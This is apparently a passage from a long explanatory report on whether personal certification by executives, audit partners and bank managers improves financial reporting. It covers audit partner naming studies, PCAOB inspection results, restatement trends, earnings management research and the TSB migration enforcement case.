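Cunningham argues more broadly against attestation, saying that it has led companies to design controls that are easy to audit and has drawn auditors' time away from difficult accounting judgements. He would give more weight to officers' certifications and board oversight. But one of his main pieces of evidence is that management's own control reports rarely mention a problem before a restatement. If this is evidence that attestation gives poor warning, it is at least as strong as evidence against officers'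 certifications.

#### Objections and present status

The five-year exemption would cover some very large businesses. Georgiev points to GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker that split off from General Electric. It has about 75,000 employees and publicly held shares worth $144 billion, and its latest annual report includes an auditor's opinion on its controls. It would no longer need that opinion because it has reported separately for less than five years. GE HealthCare and Reddit would be exempt for the same reason. Georgiev wants to keep companies in the top class if they are already there, and to give large businesses that split off from listed companies a much shorter exemption.

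He also objects to the SEC's use of the 93.5% figure. It shows that most of the market's value would still be covered, which is reassuring to someone who owns a little of everything. But audits of controls at other companies don't help someone whose savings are in one newly exempt company.

The audit profession has been lobbying too. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* stresses that about 60% of the companies that now need an attestation would no longer need one. This warning deserves attention, but the firms the Center represents would lose the fees. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Comment Letter in Response to the SEC's Proposal to Expand Scaled Disclosure* is more sympathetic, agreeing that the changes would probably reduce burdens and asking the SEC to balance this against investor protection.

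The SEC took comments until 20 July 2026 and had not approved the proposal when Umesh wrote in late September. In mid-October, Ouseph (2026) wrote in *SEC Reporting Changes Are Coming. Is Your Infrastructure Ready?* that the agency was still finalising its rules for the year and that some finance teams were waiting for the result.

The SEC is also considering a New York Stock Exchange proposal on internal audit, the department that tests a company's controls from within. Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that newly listed companies would have up to five years to set one up, and that the internal auditors' professional body wants the SEC to reject the proposal. If both proposals pass, a company could spend its first five years on the exchange with no internal audit department and no outside opinion on its controls, while its chief executive and chief financial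 officer certify its reports.

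## Whether naming the auditor improves the audit

Auditors also sign for other people's work. An audit team may spend months testing invoices and stock counts. The engagement partner, who leads the team, then decides whether the evidence supports a clean opinion, having personally seen only part of it.

Rules requiring audit partners to be named offer a cleaner test of personal certification than Sarbanes-Oxley, which changed many things at once. Several countries have made partners sign or disclose their names from a known date, so researchers can compare audits before and after that date.

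### A signature and an entry on a form

UK audit partners sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. US partners still sign only the firm's name. For reports issued since 31 January 2017, the firm must also name the partner on Form AP, which it files with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created. The firm has 35 days to file after the report first appears in an SEC filing, so investors may learn the name a month after they read the opinion.

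The PCAOB originally considered a personal signature. *What's in a Name?* (Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues, 2019) describes how the PCAOB suggested in 2009 that signing would make partners feel more accountable, much as certification was supposed to do for executives. Audit firms replied that partners already had reputations to protect, that signing would expose them to lawsuits, and that readers would mistake a team's work for one person's. The PCAOB settled for printing the name in the report, and then for the separate form. The firms were much less worried about the form, which suggests they expected it to change less.

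### What happened in Britain and the Netherlands

In *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, Carcello and Li (2013) studied the first year of the UK rule. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they looked for signs of it in the accounts. One sign was abnormal accruals, the estimate-based parts of profit that differ from what a company's circumstances would predict. For example, a company that underestimates how many customers will fail to pay reports too high a profit.

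After the rule took effect, abnormal accruals fell and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold. Meeting one can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Auditors issued more qualified reports, which express a reservation about the accounts, and reported earnings became more informative. Audit fees also rose. In a passage reprinted in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, Carcello and Li suggested that a partner who feels more accountable may have the team do more work. But partners could also have charged more simply because they felt more at risk.

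The rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Carcello and Li therefore compared the UK companies with similar ones in the US and elsewhere in Europe, and the results still generally indicated better audits. The comparison removes the effect of the crisis only if auditors in those countries reacted to it similarly.

By contrast, *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) found no substantial change in audit quality, on several measures, after the Netherlands introduced its signature rule. Dutch partners had no tradition of signing before then. The study used the UK, which did not change its own rule at the same time, as a comparison, and its calculations suggested that it would probably have detected an effect large enough to matter. Dutch partners signed their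 own names too, so a personal signature does not reliably improve audits.

*Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* (2017) gives the British result some indirect support. It compares UK companies with French, German and Dutch ones, whose audit partners had already been signing for at least two years. Significantly more analysts followed the UK companies after the signature requirement took effect. Analysts may have found the accounts more useful, but the number of analysts following a company is weak evidence of how carefully its auditors checked the accounts.

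### What happened in the United States

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group subject to a new rule with the change over the same period in a similar group not subject to it. If the fault rate fell by six percentage points where partners were newly named and by five points elsewhere, the estimated effect of the rule is a one-point drop. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

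Lauren Cunningham and colleagues used this method on the first few months of Form AP, with two main comparison groups. The first was large and mid-sized companies that had already named the partner in annual meeting materials on their websites. The researchers found 167 such companies in 2016. The second was companies whose auditors had signed their reports in the seven months before the rule took effect.

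On eight of nine measures of audit quality, the newly named partners' audits did not change significantly more than the others. On the ninth, companies began to recognise bad news in their earnings more promptly relative to good news. This could easily be chance, because if nine independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 37%. Fees rose about 4% relative to the companies that had already named their partners, but did not rise significantly relative to the other group.

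A simple before-and-after comparison makes the naming rule look more effective. According to Lauren Cunningham and colleagues, Burke and others (2018) compared only the first year of naming auditors with the year before and found smaller abnormal accruals, quicker audit reports and higher fees. Burke and others took this as support for the rule, but much of that improvement may have happened without it.

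Both comparison groups may understate the effect of naming auditors. Companies that had named their partners at annual meetings also had to start using Form AP, so this comparison understates the effect if a public register matters more than a name in a webcast. Auditors in the other group knew they would soon be named and may already have become more careful. The study could also rule out only effects larger than about a third of a standard deviation, so a modest improvement is possible.

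### Why the results may differ

A British partner signs the report that investors read, while an American partner is named on a form that few of them are likely to look up. If signing makes people more careful, the American rule misses that effect because it requires only the partner's name. American partners may also have had less room to improve, because they already faced PCAOB inspections and a greater risk of lawsuits, since US investors can bring class actions that the UK does not allow.

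These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them against each other, and the Dutch result counts against relying too much on the signature. The three countries also had different courts, regulators and economic conditions, so three studies cannot show which difference mattered.

Later work has not settled the question. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) notes that early studies of Form AP found no significant market reaction to the names and no significant change in audit quality. One reason may be that a name is of little use without a track record. The PCAOB publishes the faults it finds in audits but identifies each company only by a letter, so an investor cannot use Form AP to find out who led a faulty audit.

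A partner's involvement in a scandal may not appear in the public record. The SEC accused KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, of using confidential information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. According to *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023), KPMG withheld the names of the partners involved. Investors who saw a new partner at a KPMG client therefore could not tell a routine rotation from a dismissal.

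Naming the auditor could even make audits worse. *Audit Partner Identification, Assignment, and the Labor Market for Audit Talent*, by Deng, Kim and Ye, presents a theoretical model in which a firm may assign partners to less suitable clients, lowering audit quality, if publicity would help its best people find jobs elsewhere. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Sign-offs that nobody had earned

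A partner's approval depends on many smaller sign-offs. Staff record each test in a work paper and sign it. In the manufacturer's audit, one work paper might list the December invoices that the team compared with shipping records. The partner reviews the staff's work, and an engagement quality reviewer must then approve the audit before the firm can issue its report.

At the audit firm BF Borgers, many of these records were false. The SEC (2024) found that the owner, Benjamin Borgers, had staff copy work papers from clients' earlier audits, change the dates and pass them off as new. The papers described planning meetings that had never happened and falsely showed that Borgers and a quality reviewer had approved the work.

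One staff member at BF Borgers used several usernames to falsely sign off all the work papers within seconds, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*. Securities Lawyer 101's *SEC Permanently Bans BF Borgers and Its Owner Benjamin Borgers* reports that from January 2021 to June 2023, at least 1,625 filings and disclosures, including 336 annual reports, went out without the required quality review, an average of more than two every working day.

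The firm agreed to pay $12 million and Borgers $2 million, without admitting or denying the findings, and both accepted permanent suspensions from practising before the SEC. Firms had already been naming partners on Form AP for four years when the period covered by the charges began, and Borgers had also named the firm after himself, so being publicly named does not stop a determined cheat. Most partners are not running a fraud, though, so the case is little evidence of how naming affects them.

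One simple check on internal sign-offs is to have software flag any file in which the staff auditor, partner and reviewer all appear to have approved the same working paper within seconds of each other. A more careful forger would space the approvals out, so somebody would still have to examine the work.

### What inspectors find

PCAOB inspectors examine the audit work itself. Every year they inspect the firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and they inspect smaller firms at least once every three years. The most serious fault they report, a Part I.A deficiency, means the firm issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

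The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes one such audit, of a consumer staples company. The firm issued its opinion even though the team had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices used to record revenue in some business units, and its sample of revenue in one unit was too small.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest rates for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August.

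| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the Big Four) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found faults in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Inspectors found faults in a larger share of brokerage firm audits, 66% of those they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

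The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020 and more than doubled by 2022, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Firms had to name their partners throughout, so naming cannot explain either the rise or the later fall. But the rates show that named partners often approve audits without enough evidence.

Inspection results do not show what share of all audits is faulty, because inspectors mostly choose audits they consider risky and examine only parts of each. Of 64 Deloitte audits in 2025, they chose 48 for risk and 12 at random, and all three faulty audits came from the risky group. Every faulty Deloitte audit in 2024 had also been chosen for risk. Over the two years, inspectors found no serious faults in the 24 audits they picked at random. This is encouraging, but a firm with faults in 12% of its audits would have about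 a one in 20 chance of the same result.

A deficiency also does not mean the accounts were wrong. If an auditor never compared the manufacturer's invoices with its shipping records, the audit is deficient even if every invoice was right. The PCAOB warns against comparing deficiency rates across firms or years, because inspectors look at a different mix of audits each time.

#### Whether the improvement is real

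EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) is sceptical. It calculates that the Big Four's earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025, not 8%, and that random variation alone had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of producing so large a fall.

The article suggests the regulator may have become more lenient. The SEC has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, and audit firms can challenge findings before the board publishes them. The PCAOB also dated this year's four reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating last year's on the same day, which could mean some firms challenged their findings. The article acknowledges this is speculation, since the process is confidential.

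Lenient inspectors are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because fault rates were already falling in the 2024 inspection results, which the PCAOB published under its previous leadership. But the fault rate depends on the inspectors as well as the auditors, and outsiders cannot separate their effects without seeing the draft findings.

### Certifying the whole firm

An engagement partner is accountable for one audit, but QC 1000, a PCAOB standard due to take effect on 15 December 2026, will make firm leaders accountable for the system behind all of a firm's audits. The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of QC 1000* (2024) explains that a firm must identify what could make its audits go wrong, adopt policies to prevent it, and correct the failures it finds. Each year the firm must evaluate whether the system works and report the result to the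 PCAOB. The person responsible for running the system must certify the report, much as a chief executive certifies a company's controls.

The SEC approved QC 1000 in September 2024 by three votes to two, with the Republican members objecting to a hasty process and to burdens on smaller firms, according to Global Relay's *SEC approves new PCAOB Quality Control Standard QC 1000*. It was to apply from December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed it by a year. Lynn (2026), in *PCAOB to Consider Amendments to Quality Control Standard*, cites a Reuters report that SEC chairman Paul Atkins pushed for the delay after hearing from audit firms.

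The PCAOB proposed cutting back several requirements in June 2026 and adopted the cuts in September. The SEC approved them on 2 November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The December start date has not changed (Prickett, 2026, *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation comes into force*).

#### Who signs, and who checks the signer

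The certification survived, but more than one person may now share it. The original standard gave each main role to a single individual within the firm to make clear who was accountable. The PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026) proposed letting firms divide the roles and assign them to outsiders, with each person accountable only for their own part. Firms had argued that ethics and independence, for example, require different skills, and that the best-qualified person may work for another firm in the same international network. That is reasonable, but nobody may be accountable for a problem that falls between two people's duties.

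The PCAOB also dropped the external quality control function. Each firm that audits more than 100 public companies (13 firms in 2024) would have needed at least one independent person to evaluate the main judgments behind its report on its own quality control system. Firms complained about the cost and said qualified people were hard to find.

In *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*, Ho describes a better argument from the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis. He argued that the reviewer would have a reason not to challenge the firm, because the firm would choose and pay the reviewer and could remove them. But companies pay their auditors too, and auditors who test controls still find many problems that managers missed, so a reviewer with an imperfect incentive can be better than none.

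Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for the PCAOB's investor advisers, said that some form of independent challenge was critical and thought the board had overstated the cost. George Botic, a board member, voted for the changes but was disappointed that the board had not kept the requirement for the five firms that each audit more than 500 companies. Their clients make up about 98% of the US stock market by value, and Botic doubted that those firms would have had much trouble finding or paying for a reviewer.

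Without that reviewer, inspections become the main outside test of whether a firm's certification is true. If a firm's leader certified that its system was effective while inspectors found serious faults in a third of its audits, the firm would have to explain the discrepancy. When the PCAOB (2026) adopted the changes, however, Logothetis said that it also hoped to refocus its inspections on firms' quality control systems. If inspectors review fewer individual audits as a result, investors will have less evidence for judging the new certifications.

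## Whether certified accounts became more accurate

Inspection results show how well auditors did their work, not whether company accounts improved once executives had to certify them. Researchers looked for early evidence in share prices, because the SEC had made some executives swear to their accounts shortly before Congress passed the Act.

### The order of June 2002

On 27 June 2002, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, all with annual revenue of about $1.2 billion or more, to state under oath that their latest annual report and later filings were accurate and complete, or to explain under oath why they could not. Journal of Accountancy's *Financial Reporting* (2002) quotes an SEC spokesman who said that many good executives had been "tarred with the brush of scandal" and could now vouch for their numbers. The spokesman added that investors should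 know about any further restatements as soon as possible.

About 690 of the companies had to file by 14 August. Griffin (2003), working with David Lont, counted 631 that met the deadline and 64 that missed it, many of them with an extension. Only 334 filings fully met the SEC's requirements by the end of the next day. In *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, Hirtle (2003) reported that companies that failed to certify were bankrupt or already had well-known accounting problems. Griffin and Lont noted that the first certifications did not uncover many restatements.

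The small number of corrections is the most direct evidence the order provides about whether officers checked the accounts. The oath covered accounts that companies had already published, so officers could make them more accurate only by rechecking them and correcting any errors. Either these large companies' accounts had few errors that rechecking would catch, or few officers rechecked them.

### How investors reacted

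An event study estimates how far an event moved a company's share price beyond what the wider market would explain. Researchers use earlier months to work out how the shares usually follow the market, and then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return),

where *β* is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market and *α* is their average daily drift. Suppose the manufacturer's shares have no drift and usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. If the market rises 1% on the day the chief executive swears to the accounts, and the shares rise 1.7%, the abnormal return is 0.5%. Many things can move one company's shares by that much, so researchers average the abnormal returns of many companies and test whether the average is larger than chance would usually produce.

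In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2002), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem studied 688 companies and found no significant market reaction, whether or not the officers certified. According to Yeager in *FSU researcher*, Haslem thought investors had already worked out which companies were good and which were bad.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006) came to the opposite conclusion in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*. Companies whose officers certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average. The gap between buying and selling prices for these companies' shares also narrowed, which suggests that traders worried less about dealing with someone better informed. Gains tended to be larger at companies that were under investigation, recorded revenue aggressively or used Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor.

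Hirtle studied only the parent companies of banks and found that shares in 42 of them gained an average of 0.3% to 0.6% on the day of certification. In a 2005 revision covering 40 of these companies, Hirtle put the total gain at 0.85% to 1%, allowing for the possibility that the first banks to certify had reassured investors about the rest. Only banks that certified at least five days early had significant gains on the day they certified. The gains were larger at banks that outsiders would find hard to judge, such as those with riskier lending.

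These studies covered overlapping groups of companies over the same few weeks, so the average effect was probably small enough that whether a study detected it depended on the method. Thirty of the 42 banks certified in the last three days, so news about banks on any of those days could have looked like a dozen separate reactions to certification. Hirtle's methods allowed for this, but such news still makes a small effect harder to detect.

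Griffin and Lont objected to Bhattacharya and colleagues' test for unusual price swings because its comparison period included the certification days themselves and it did not remove the effect of earnings announcements on the same dates. When Griffin and Lont measured the size of price movements regardless of direction, they found larger swings than usual around the order, the passage of the Act and the first certifications. Investors evidently paid attention, but the larger swings do not show that they trusted the accounts more. Griffin thought investors were uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification would cost.

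#### Why a price gain need not mean more checking

Suppose investors think there is a 98% chance that the manufacturer's chief executive will swear to the accounts. The shares would be worth $100 if the chief executive does and $80 if not. Before the deadline they trade at 0.98 × $100 + 0.02 × $80, or $99.60. When the chief executive swears, they rise to $100, a gain of about 0.4%, which is within Hirtle's original range.

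That gain can occur without anyone checking an invoice, as long as investors believe that an officer who knew of a serious problem would refuse to swear. If investors had thought there was only a 90% chance that the chief executive of an Andersen client would swear, the gain would be about 2%, which fits the pattern Chang and colleagues found. At a company where investors were 99.9% sure the chief executive would swear, the gain would be 0.02%, too small for any of these studies to detect, even if the officers had spent weeks going over the accounts.

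Zhang and Wiersema proposed in *Stock Market Reaction to CEO Certification* (2009) that a chief executive's background also affected how investors reacted. This too concerns whether investors believed the signer, not how much work the signer had done.

### Manipulating profits after the Act

Profit differs from cash because accountants often record sales and costs before the money moves. Researchers call the difference accruals:

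accruals = profit − cash from operations.

The manufacturer reported a profit of $10 million. If its operations brought in $6 million in cash, the remaining $4 million was accruals. Suppose that companies with similar sales growth and equipment usually have accruals of about $2 million. The unexplained $2 million is the manufacturer's discretionary accruals, which the studies of audit partners call abnormal accruals. Here they equal the false profit from the December invoices, which the sales staff recorded before any customer had paid. The method is rough, because an honest company can also have high discretionary accruals if it shipped a large order just before the end of the year.

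Managers can also raise reported profit through business decisions, a practice researchers call real earnings management. The manufacturer might offer a discount to customers who take delivery in December instead of January, or postpone repairs until the new year. Because the machines ship in December, the officers can truthfully certify the sales, even though the discount cost the company money.

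According to Crews and Wilson's review, *Sarbanes-Oxley and earnings quality*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies manipulated earnings less through accruals and more through business decisions in the first several years after the Act. Several other early studies had similar results. If these studies are right, the accounts became more accurate, but some companies made worse decisions to reach the same profit targets. Certification could encourage this switch, because it makes a false invoice riskier for the officers without making a wasteful discount riskier.

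The fall in accrual manipulation is less certain than the rise in real earnings management. Pincus, Wu and Wang repeated the 2008 study in 2020 and found the rise but only weak evidence of the fall. Both kinds of manipulation also fluctuated in later years. Rutledge, Karim and Luo (2014) found that manipulation fell at companies with a Big Four auditor but not at others. Kama and Melumad (2020) suggested that some of the fall was only apparent, because companies had begun to manage how accruals turned into cash, which makes manipulation harder for outsiders to detect.

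Comparing the years before and after 2002 also has a weakness that no measure of accruals can fix. Manipulation would probably have declined after 2002 under almost any law, because that year was so extreme. Crews and Wilson count 24 major US accounting scandals in 2002, compared with 15 in the previous two decades. Interviewed around that time, one executive said companies were going out of their way to assure people that they were not manipulating their accounts. That caution could fade as people forget the scandals.

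### The course of restatements

A restatement is more concrete evidence of inaccurate accounts than an unusual accrual, because the company admits that its published figures were wrong. If the error is serious, the company announces that investors should no longer rely on the old accounts and issues corrected ones. Accountants call this a "Big R" restatement, as Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends* explains. For a lesser error, the company can make a "little r" restatement, which revises the old figures where they appear for comparison in its next report.

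Restatements of both kinds surged after the Act and peaked at 1,788 in 2006, according to Cunningham. By 2020 they had fallen to their lowest in 20 years (Murphy, 2021), which suggests they were below their level just before the Act.

The number of restatements then jumped in 2021. *Restatements* (2025) reports that the smallest class of filer disclosed 1,136 that year. These companies accounted for 77% of the total, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), so there were about 1,475 in all. Most came from special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs), shells that raise money from investors to buy a private business. After SEC staff issued guidance on how to account for warrants, which are rights to buy shares later, many SPACs had to correct the same kind of entry at once. The officers had certified figures that turned out to be wrong, but the episode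 is poor evidence that they were careless.

Restatements fell from 477 in 2024 to 391 in 2025, according to Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*. Only 2020 had fewer in Ideagen's 20-year database. Hood (2026), in *Financial restatements drop 18%*, describes the fall as part of a long-term decline.

Part of the decline in restatements reflects the falling number of public companies, which Cunningham puts at about 6,500 around the time of the Act and 4,000 now. Even if that whole drop came after 2006, a constant restatement rate would have produced about 1,100 restatements in 2025. The actual number was little more than a third of that.

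#### Reissues and revisions

According to Ideagen's *Annual Report (Form 10-K) Restatements*, reissues outnumbered revisions among corrections to annual reports in 2005, but revisions consistently outnumbered reissues from 2007 to 2020. The SPAC corrections reversed this in 2021. Ideagen takes the earlier shift toward revisions as a sign that errors had become less serious.

However, companies have some choice about how to classify an error, and officers who could lose pay after a restatement have a reason to prefer a quiet revision. Intelligize's *Companies Less Likely to Do “Big R” Financial Restatements* describes a pizza chain that decided against a full reissue even though the corrections changed some figures by more than 5%, which people often treat as the threshold for reissuing.

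Reissues continued at a rate of about 3% a year from 2005 to 2024, excluding most of the SPAC warrant cases, according to the PCAOB's *Financial Restatements and Auditor Turnover* (2025). If that rate applied every year and the years were independent, a company that stayed public for ten years would have about a 26% chance of at least one reissue.

Fraud was involved in about 3% of all restatements from 2013 to 2022, and 7% of material ones, according to research that GAO cites. Some frauds may never be discovered, and companies may describe others as mistakes. Still, criminal penalties for knowingly making false statements can directly deter only a minority of the errors that companies correct, and a signature can prevent an honest mistake only if it leads someone to check the accounts.

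### Why fewer restatements may not mean fewer errors

The number of restatements depends on how many companies publish errors and on how many of those errors someone later finds. In a hypothetical market of 5,000 companies, the count might change as follows.

| Stage | Companies with an error | Share found | Restatements |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before stricter checks | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Stricter checks begin | 500 | 60% | 300 |
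| Companies make fewer errors | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| Checks become lax again | 250 | 30% | 75 |

Restatements double when stricter checks begin, although the accounts are no worse than before. Once companies make half as many errors, the count returns to its starting level, and someone who compared only those two years would conclude that the rules had achieved nothing. The final fall to 75 comes entirely from finding fewer errors, although it looks like the best result.

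Restatements probably jumped after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 partly because more errors were being caught. They peaked about two years after auditors began testing controls at larger companies, when old errors were likely to surface. Plumlee and Yohn (2010) found that many companies blamed their restatements on unintentional errors and confusion over new guidance. Cunningham reads the surge and later fluctuations as a sign that the Act did not materially reduce errors, but better detection would also produce a surge.

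Changes of auditor provide further evidence that the number of reissued accounts depends on who examines them. The PCAOB's staff found that 29% of companies that reissued their accounts had changed auditor in the previous year, compared with 11% of all companies. If 3% of all companies reissue their accounts, the rate would be about 7.9% among those with a new auditor and 2.4% among the others. New auditors may find errors that their predecessors missed, though companies in trouble may also be more likely to change auditors.

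Weaker detection could have contributed to the low number of restatements in 2025. The consultancy Brattle reports that the PCAOB and SEC began 39 enforcement actions against auditors that year, down from 58 in 2024, and that the SEC accounted for only two. An auditor who fears the regulator less may look less hard for old errors. But inspectors also found fewer faults in large firms' audits, which would be consistent with a real improvement if the inspections were as strict as before. Enforcement usually follows an error by years, so the drop in cases is unlikely to explain much of that year's fall in restatements.

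### Separating the signature from the rest of the Act

Even if accounts improved, certification was only one possible cause. The Act also created the PCAOB, limited the other services auditors could sell to their clients, made audit partners rotate, and gave audit committees the power to hire and fire auditors. Auditors began testing controls soon afterwards. Meanwhile, investors were nervous, and Arthur Andersen had collapsed.

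Some researchers have used foreign companies to remove the effect of the general mood. Lobo and Zhou (2010) compared Canadian companies that also listed their shares in the US, and so had to follow the Act, with Canadian companies listed only at home. Discretionary accruals fell at the US-listed companies, especially those whose accounting had been aggressive. Dutillieux, Francis and Willekens (2016) found that Belgian subsidiaries of US companies had smaller accruals and recognised losses sooner than other Belgian subsidiaries. These comparisons are stronger than a before-and-after study, but they measure the effect of the whole Act, not certification alone. The Belgian result is equally consistent with a cascade that made subsidiary managers more careful and with pressure from the parent's auditors.

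Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million size threshold for Section 404 and found smaller discretionary accruals at the companies above it. Officers in both groups signed the Section 302 certification, so the difference most likely comes from the control assessment and the auditor's tests.

The SEC's figures on material restatements, which GAO reproduces, are a reminder of how much accuracy varies among companies whose officers all certify.

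| Class of company | Auditor attestation | Average yearly rate of material restatement, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---:|
| Emerging growth companies | exempt | 4.0% |
| Other non-accelerated filers | exempt | 2.5% |
| Accelerated filers | required | 2.7% |
| Large accelerated filers | required | 1.5% |

Emerging growth companies are recently listed businesses with revenue below a set limit. They restated their accounts more than twice as often as the largest companies, although their officers signed the same certification form. Being new and having small accounting departments may explain more of the gap than their exemption from auditor attestation, since other exempt companies restated about as often as accelerated filers.

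The cost of certification is as hard to isolate as its benefit. In a sample of 96 companies, too few to represent all public companies, GAO found that audit fees were 19% higher at those that needed an attestation, after controlling for revenue. A 2023 survey by the consultancy Protiviti put internal compliance costs at about $700,000 a year for companies with a single location and $1.6 million for those with ten or more. But the staff and software used for compliance also serve other purposes, and GAO gives no separate figure for certification.

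The June 2002 order could have provided a cleaner test by letting researchers compare companies just above the $1.2 billion revenue threshold, whose officers had to certify under oath, with similar companies just below it. But the SEC extended certification to all public companies on 29 August, nine weeks after the order, which left too little time for differences in the accounts to appear.

#### India's 2013 company law

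Shette and Kuntluru (2025), in *Does CEO/CFO certification impact earnings quality?*, come closer to isolating the effect of the signature. They studied 4,128 Indian companies for two years before and two years after the Companies Act 2013, which required the chief executive and finance chief to certify annual accounts but not quarterly results. The same companies' quarterly results from those years therefore serve as a comparison.

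The researchers looked for signs that managers had rounded profits up. A manager whose company has earned 398 million rupees may be tempted to report 401 million, because it sounds like much more. If many managers do this, the second digit of reported profits will be 0 too often and 9 too rarely. Benford's law, a formula for how often each digit appears in many naturally varying sets of figures, predicts a second digit of 0 in about 12% of cases and 9 in about 8.5%.

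Annual profits departed significantly from these shares before the law but not after it. Quarterly profits showed no improvement. A change in the economy or in attitudes to fraud would probably have affected both, so the difference supports the idea that certification made annual profits more accurate.

The evidence is fairly weak. With about 8,000 annual results in each period, a 0.8-percentage-point excess of zeros would be statistically significant and a 0.6-point excess would not, but the difference between them could easily be chance. The same law made many companies rotate their auditors, who examine annual accounts more thoroughly than quarterly ones. Indian stock exchange rules had already required a similar certificate to the board since 2006.

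Shette and Kuntluru recommend making certification compulsory for quarterly results too. If India did this without changing its other rules at the same time, researchers could see whether the rounding disappeared from quarterly profits as well.

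## Signature rules in banking, engineering and medicines

In India, as in the US, certifying officers sign accounts that other people have already finished. By contrast, a senior manager at a British bank answers for one area of the business all year round, an American engineer must control a design while it takes shape, and, under European rules, a scientist at a medicines company can stop a batch from going on sale.

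### Senior managers in British banks

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after few bankers were held personally accountable for their banks' failures in the financial crisis. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that lists what they answer for. Before they start, senior managers normally need approval from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of banks, or the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers.

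If the bank breaks a rule in the manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began, so the regulators have to prove that they did not. Even so, a manager who never heard about a problem can be liable for not looking. A US officer who certifies a report "based on my knowledge" has more protection.

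#### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds. Its new Spanish owner, Sabadell, wanted to move it to a British version of Sabadell's own platform. Sabadell's technology subsidiaries, known together as SABIS, would build and run the platform with outside suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the role of Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, whose statement of responsibilities covered the migration programme. He was also responsible for the bank's relationship with SABIS, and had been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company before joining TSB.

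Abarca had the power to delay the move, and in September 2017 he played a key part in postponing it from November. The new plan soon fell behind too. TSB moved a few services early, in groups, and had trouble with each group, but Abarca did not make sure the bank formally reassessed whether SABIS could cope with the rest.

On 5 April 2018, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, but it had not finished all the tests. The letter also referred to confirmations from important suppliers, but some had not arrived, and the suppliers' statements contained caveats. Abarca then told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was ready and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. He did not attach the letter, and the board's papers did not include it.

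TSB moved its customers over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The data arrived intact, but many customers could not use online, mobile or telephone banking, and all 550 branches had problems. Some customers waited more than six months for normal service, and the bank paid £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB’s ex-information head for IT failings*. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023, the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled.

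TSB had a cascade of assurances, though it did not call it one. The suppliers assured SABIS, SABIS assured Abarca, and Abarca assured the board. The PRA found that some assurances were statements of "good intention or expectation", and that Abarca had not verified whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' claims critically. The PRA did not have to show that Abarca knew the platform was unready. John Stumpf of Wells Fargo had also relied too heavily on assurances from subordinates, but the SEC had to use a different law to penalise him for carelessness.

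The fine gives managers little reason to check when nothing seems wrong. Even if every bad assurance led to a fine of £81,620, a check that cut the risk of a bad assurance by two percentage points would justify only about £1,600 of the manager's time.

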